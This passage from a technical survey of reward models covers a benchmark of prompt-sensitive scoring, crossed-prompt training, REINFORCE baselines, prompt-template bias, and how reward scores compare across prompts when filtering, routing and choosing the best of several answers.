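The benchmark measures how often a scorer prefers the right response to each of the others, how often it puts the right response first, and how often it ranks all four identically under a prompt and both paraphrases. The first row of the table is a calculation, and the others are the benchmark's results:

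| Scorer | Pairs correct (%) | Best of four correct (%) | Same ranking for all paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3 235B, ranks all four | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judges each as good or not | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grades each from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

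Even the best of the 24 scorers failed to pick the right response about half the time. RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model, got 50.0 percent of pairs and 25.2 percent of four-way choices right, which is no better than a scorer that isn't given the prompt. Implicit rewards did poorly too. The implicit reward from the Tulu 3 project's DPO policy picked the right response 31.1 percent of the time, compared with 39.3 percent for the same project's reward model.

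The last column can mislead, because a scorer can be perfectly consistent by ignoring the prompt. The measure is also strict, since swapping the second and third responses counts as a failure. Paraphrasing may not fully explain the low figures for models that rank all four responses at once, because the benchmark shuffles the responses before showing them to these models. Grading from 1 to 10 produces many ties, which count as errors and lower the accuracy in the bottom row.

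These items take a lot of work to make. The 3,371 candidate requests yielded 1,097 finished items, and each needed four responses, 12 prompts and checks by at least two language models. People inspected only a fifth of the items, so the right answers are mostly the opinion of language models, and a perfect scorer might not reach 100 percent. The differences are also all in style, and the mathematics and code in every response are checked for correctness, so the benchmark is a weak test of whether a scorer can recognise an answer that is wrong for its prompt.

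### Prompts that give away the answer

Crossing the prompts and responses removes shortcuts that use only the prompt or only the response, but a scorer can still match superficial features of one to the other. The model that wrote the new prompts had to avoid naming the style labels, but the lawyer's prompt still includes the phrase "precise, objective definition", and the response it should match had the label "strictly objective". The workshop prompt includes a request for a "conversational tone". A scorer could choose correctly by connecting these words with formal or casual language, without using any information about what a lawyer or a teenager needs.

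Even the length of the prompt could be a clue. The lawyer's prompt has 23 words and goes with a terse response, while the workshop prompt has 82 and goes with a verbose one. Paraphrases don't remove these clues, because they keep the stated preference and may keep the length.

Matching such words helps when users state what they want but fails when they only imply it. A harder version of the test would keep the mention of teenage readers but drop the request for a conversational tone.

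### Training on crossed prompts

*IOPO* (2024) uses the crossed comparison to train a policy on requests with many constraints. It takes two instructions that differ in a few constraints, with a response to each, and trains the policy to rank the two matched instruction-response pairs above the two mismatched ones. The reasoning is that a model trained only to compare responses to a fixed instruction can easily miss individual constraints.

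This requires two responses that each follow their own instruction perfectly. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) argues that such responses are hard to get and proposes editing the instruction instead. The method samples responses, keeps the constraints that a response satisfies and reverses those it fails. If a poem breaks a rule against rhyme, the edited instruction requires rhyme, so the poem follows it perfectly. Reversing more constraints also widens the gap between good and bad responses.

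Editing the instruction afterwards has another advantage over RLCD, because the response already exists and the edit can't affect it. But crossed data can still teach a scorer the wrong thing. The reversed twins in Section 3, which used instructions to write the longest or shortest possible answer, made a small reward model less accurate on ordinary pairs. An instruction to rhyme also states the feature that decides the label, so training on such edits may teach a scorer to reward compliance with explicit requests without making it better at inferring unstated ones.

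## When do scores have to be comparable across prompts?

Training on same-prompt pairs leaves each prompt's overall score level undetermined (Section 2). Benchmarks such as RewardBench can't check that level, because they too compare answers to the same prompt. Whether this matters depends on what a developer does with the scores. The table shows what happens if every answer to one prompt gains the same number of points:

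| Use of the scores | Effect |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | None |
| Comparing two chatbots on the same prompts | None, because both averages rise equally |
| Reinforcement learning that subtracts each prompt's average score | None |
| Reinforcement learning with one baseline for all prompts | Noisier updates, with nearly the same average |
| Sending each query to the model with the highest predicted score | None |
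| Trying a small model first, then a larger one if the answer scores below a threshold | Changes which queries reach the larger model |
| Keeping the top 30 percent of a pool of answers | Changes which answers stay |
| Accepting every answer above one threshold | Changes which answers pass |

### Noise in reinforcement learning

REINFORCE, the simplest form of reinforcement learning, changes a response's probability in proportion to its score. Suppose the policy writes each of the two goldfish poems from Section 2 half the time, and the poems score 4.0 and 2.0. The update to the log-odds of the first poem is +2.0 when the policy writes that poem and −1.0 when it writes the other, for an average of +0.5. If both scores rise by 10, the updates become +7.0 and −6.0. The average is still +0.5, but the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 6.5, so estimating the average with the same precision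 takes about 19 times as many samples.

Subtracting a baseline (Section 4) reduces this noise, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If the baseline is the poems' average score of 3.0, the update is +0.5 whichever poem the policy writes.

Methods differ in how they compute the baseline. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average score, so the prompt effect cancels. *REINFORCE++* (2025) describes a variant that saves compute by sampling one response per prompt and using the average of the whole batch as the baseline. *BASIS* (2026) points out that such a shared baseline may be far from the right value for an individual prompt. In the pool from Section 2, the poems average 3.0 and the functions 5.0, so the shared baseline is 4.0. The better poem, at 4.0, is then not reinforced, while the worse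 function, at 4.5, becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it. These errors balance out over many samples, but they slow training.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the baseline can matter a good deal. The team used the same reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with REINFORCE and with PPO. REINFORCE sampled four responses per prompt and used the average reward of the other three as each response's baseline, while PPO trained a second network to predict the baseline. The REINFORCE model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 57.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, and the PPO model reached 43.8 percent. The team suspects that errors in the learned baseline caused the gap, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

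Many methods also divide the scores by a standard deviation. Using each prompt's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose answers all get similar scores, such as very easy or very hard questions. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared dividing by the prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing, and found no significant difference.

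### Prompt-template bias

A developer can subtract a prompt effect only if the network represents it as a constant for each prompt, which it may not do. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that because a reward model reads the prompt and response as one text, the part of the score that comparisons leave undetermined tends to depend on whatever the answers to a prompt have in common. If every answer to a request for a technical article is a technical article, the effect of that format cancels in every training pair, so training doesn't prevent the model from scoring the format highly.

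This *prompt-template bias* does no harm until the policy writes a technical article for someone who wanted something else. Two answers to the same prompt can then differ in format, so the bias can affect best-of-n too. In one example, a user asked for an advertising slogan about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technical article higher (−3.01) than an advertisement (−3.15).

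The team's remedy adds a small layer that reads the network's state at the end of the prompt and predicts a level $C(x)$. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\big[r(x,y_c) - C(x)\big]^2 + \big[r(x,y_r) - C(x)\big]^2$$

During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts $C(x)$ from each score. With this method, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76. The subtraction can't have changed their order, because it lowers or raises both scores by the same amount. The change must come from the extra penalty's effect on the scorer or from ordinary variation between training runs. If $C(x)$ equals the average of a pair's two scores, the penalty is half the square of the gap between them, so it mainly discourages large gaps.

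The evidence for the method on its own is mixed. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with the corrected rewards scored 31.6 on a reading test, compared with 29.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its MT-Bench score was lower, at 2.98 compared with 3.09. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions dropped from 89.7 to 74.0 percent. Correcting for length as well worked much better, raising the MT-Bench score to 3.67. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties reduce the reward model's accuracy.

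### Filtering a pool

For filtering, each prompt's overall score level may be worth keeping. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure this. It keeps the highest-scoring 30 percent of a pool of answers to many prompts and reports their average quality, using labels hidden from the scorer. It reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four answers each, so the filter keeps 454 of 1,512 answers. Keeping answers at random would give an average rating of 2.83, and keeping the highest-rated ones would give 3.73.

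To find out whether learning the right level for each prompt improves filtering, the researchers trained scorers on ratings and varied one part of the loss. Write $e_j$ for the difference between an answer's score and its rating, and $\bar e$ for the average of these differences over the $n$ answers to a prompt. The squared error then splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}$$

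The first term concerns differences between answers to the same prompt. The second compares the prompt's average score with its average rating. One group of scorers learned from both terms, another learned from averages shuffled among the prompts, and a third learned from the first term alone, which leaves the prompt's level free, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. All three used the same 5,239 prompts, the same settings and five matching random seeds. The table gives results on 1,123 other HelpSteer prompts:

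| Model size | Prompt averages in training | Within-prompt accuracy | Average rating of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| 1.7B | Shuffled | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| 1.7B | None | 0.761 | 3.226 |
| 0.6B | Correct | 0.734 | 3.297 |
| 0.6B | Shuffled | 0.737 | 3.175 |
| 0.6B | None | 0.742 | 3.202 |

At both sizes, the scorer with the best within-prompt accuracy selected worse data than the one trained on correct averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the answers it kept were rated 0.118 points lower (before rounding), and they were rated lower for all five seeds. The two scorers' accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy would overlook a larger difference in the quality of the selected data.

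A second experiment used 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, and added a scorer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. On the main pool, the 1.7-billion-parameter scorer with correct averages kept answers rated 0.180 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry scorer kept. In best-of-four selection, its advantage was only 0.016 points, which could be due to chance. A likely reason is that a pair's average rating can show that both answers are bad, which can't be learned from a comparison of the two.

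### Subtracting the level from released models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six released reward models. For each prompt, they generated twelve additional answers with two small language models, averaged their scores, and subtracted that average from the scores of the four original answers. This *reference centring* leaves the order of the answers to each prompt unchanged. The table shows its effect on the filter:

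| Reward model | Trained mainly on | Average rating of kept answers | Change after centring | Kept answers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| ArmoRM 8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| URM 8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| DPA 7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

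Every model selected worse answers after centring. The loss is the share of answers replaced times the difference in average rating between the removed answers and their replacements. For the first Skywork model, centring replaced half of the kept answers. The removed answers had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, so the loss was 0.33 points. Two closed models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points. WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions, lost 0.17.

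For the two Skywork models, filtering by a predictor that gave all four answers to a prompt the same value produced better sets than filtering by the centred scores. With the first model, the kept answers averaged 3.05 using this prompt-only predictor and 2.94 using the centred scores alone. For these two models, information about which prompts had good answers helped the filter more than information about which answer to each prompt was best. For the other four, filtering by the centred scores produced better sets.

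The result mostly held for two other kinds of quality. On a test of following checkable instructions, centring lowered the share of kept answers that met every instruction by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, centring clearly reduced the amount of important content for four of the six models, but ArmoRM showed no loss. These tests changed the subject, the source of the answers and the measure of quality together, so they can't show which change explains the exception.

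The average score of the reference answers also depends on how well the small language models answer the prompt. If they write poor answers to hard prompts, centring removes some real differences in quality along with any arbitrary constant. The choice of generator also matters. Using six answers from a third small model reduced the loss for every scorer but did not eliminate it.

Comparing scores across datasets is even harder. A threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46 to 60 percent of the answers for five of the six models, so a developer can't safely reuse a threshold on new data.

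### Ratings or comparisons?

Unlike comparisons between answers to the same prompt, ratings constrain how high a prompt's scores are overall, so a scorer trained on ratings should be the safer choice for filtering. *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides an unusually fair test of the two kinds of label, because the same annotators rated both answers to each prompt, then chose between them and stated how strong their preference was.

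A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 93.0 percent on RewardBench when trained on helpfulness ratings. When trained on the comparisons, it scored 91.5 percent with the ordinary loss and 92.7 percent with a loss that gave stronger preferences more weight. Training first on ratings and then on the weighted comparisons raised the score to 93.7 percent, so the two kinds of labels partly complement each other. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal ratings.

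Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend training on ratings when scores will be used to filter across prompts, because the scores then stay close to the 0-to-4 rating scale and keep its meaning. Their best comparison-trained model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and they advise using such scores only to compare answers to the same prompt.

Poolwise suggests that this advice is too strict. The three released models trained on comparisons kept answers rated 3.20 to 3.27, well above random choice and only slightly below the 3.28 to 3.33 for models trained on ratings. Two of the models trained on ratings had also used HelpSteer ratings in training. The models trained on comparisons have useful score levels even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee them.

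In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict a reward model's average score from the prompt alone. They took three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and, for each of five language models, averaged the scores of 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts. A linear predictor given only an embedding of the prompt explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in one reward model's averages on new prompts, and 22 to 45 percent for the other two. They suggest this may be because training data contain many prompts but few answers to each, which may favour a single scale that works for all prompts, or because refusals score badly under any prompt.

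### Is the variation between prompts real?

If answers to the same prompt get similar scores, much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the share of variation between prompts on HelpSteer2 was 34 to 64 percent for the six released reward models. For human ratings of the same answers, it was about zero, so two answers to one prompt were no more alike in rating than answers to different prompts.

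This is weaker evidence than it seems that the reward models' prompt levels are spurious, because human ratings depend on how they are collected. HelpSteer2 annotators saw both answers together, so they may have used the scale to separate the two, which would hide differences between prompts. In the original HelpSteer, where annotators rated answers independently, 26 percent of the variation in ratings was between prompts. But the two datasets also used different annotators and different sources of answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of seeing answers together.

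The share is also a poor guide to how well a scorer filters. Stretching the top of the scale can change the share, but the answers stay in the same order, so the filter keeps the same set. Conversely, two scorers can have equal shares and put different prompts at the top.

Tests of what the levels contain give mixed results. On HelpSteer, a prompt's average score on two of its answers correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 with people's average rating of the other two. People's own average ratings of the two pairs correlated at 0.38, so the scorers captured much of what one could hope to predict. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction nearly eliminated the correlation between scores and ratings, but answers to the same original prompt still scored alike. The useful part of the level therefore depends on the scorer having the prompt, while some of the clustering comes from features that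 the answers share.

Other parts of the level look like bias. All 17 models tested scored answers to the longer half of HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts lower than answers to the shorter half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although people rated the two sets of answers about equally helpful.

### The opposite mistake

Within-prompt accuracy is a poor predictor of filtering performance, and agreement across a whole dataset can be an equally poor predictor of best-of-n performance. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from a public chatbot leaderboard. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would accept, but choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have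 given.

Prompt averages explain most of the gap. About 74 percent of the variation in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variation in the labels lay between prompts. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Its contribution to the overall correlation is

$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

so about seven eighths of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts had good answers.

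Ties added to the problem, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 67 percent of the time. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, it achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 21 percent when it scored the same pairs separately. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed computing budget.

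### Choosing which model answers

Routing sends each query to one of several language models, ideally a cheap one when it can answer well. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict the average score of each model's answers and choose the model with the highest prediction after subtracting a penalty for cost. The prompt effect is the same for every model, so it cancels when the predictions are compared. Its contribution to the prediction errors also cancels if all the predictors learn from the same prompts, because the predictors are linear regressions and respond to an added constant in the same way. Changing the scale of the scores would matter, though, because it would change how much extra quality justifies a larger model.

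For two of three scorers, their router did at least as well as sending every query in a category to that category's best model, and it came close for the third. This shows that the predictions capture differences between models, but it can't show whether score levels are comparable across prompts. Systems that try a cheap model first and accept its answer if the score is high enough do depend on those levels. If Python answers get 2 extra points for no good reason, such a system will accept bad functions and send good poems to the expensive model.

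### Keeping the level and removing it

Wang, Shi and colleagues remove the part of the score that depends only on the prompt, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show a benefit from keeping it, but they measure different outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't select its prompts, so information that Python requests usually get good answers doesn't help it write a better poem. That information can help a filter, which selects among prompts.

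A developer who needs both can train the scorer on ratings and subtract each prompt's average during reinforcement learning. A scorer that never learned a meaningful level for each prompt can't supply one later. Learning that level may slightly reduce within-prompt accuracy, as it did in the HelpSteer experiment. On the HelpSteer2 pairs, however, the scorer trained with correct averages ordered answers better than the one trained without them.

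Even for filtering, the highest average rating may be the wrong goal. Raw scores favour prompts that already have good answers. After centring, the filter took 28 to 91 more of its 454 answers from the third of prompts with the worst-rated candidates. Those answers lower the average rating, but a language model may benefit more from examples of difficult requests than from another good answer to an easy one.

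Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this in a preliminary experiment by training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on data filtered by either raw or centred scores. The two training sets shared only 30 percent of their combined contents, but judges preferred neither model to the other, and each beat the starting model in only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons. The judges were unreliable. When the answers swapped places, one judge gave the same verdict on at most 27 percent of prompts and the other on at most 12 percent, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.
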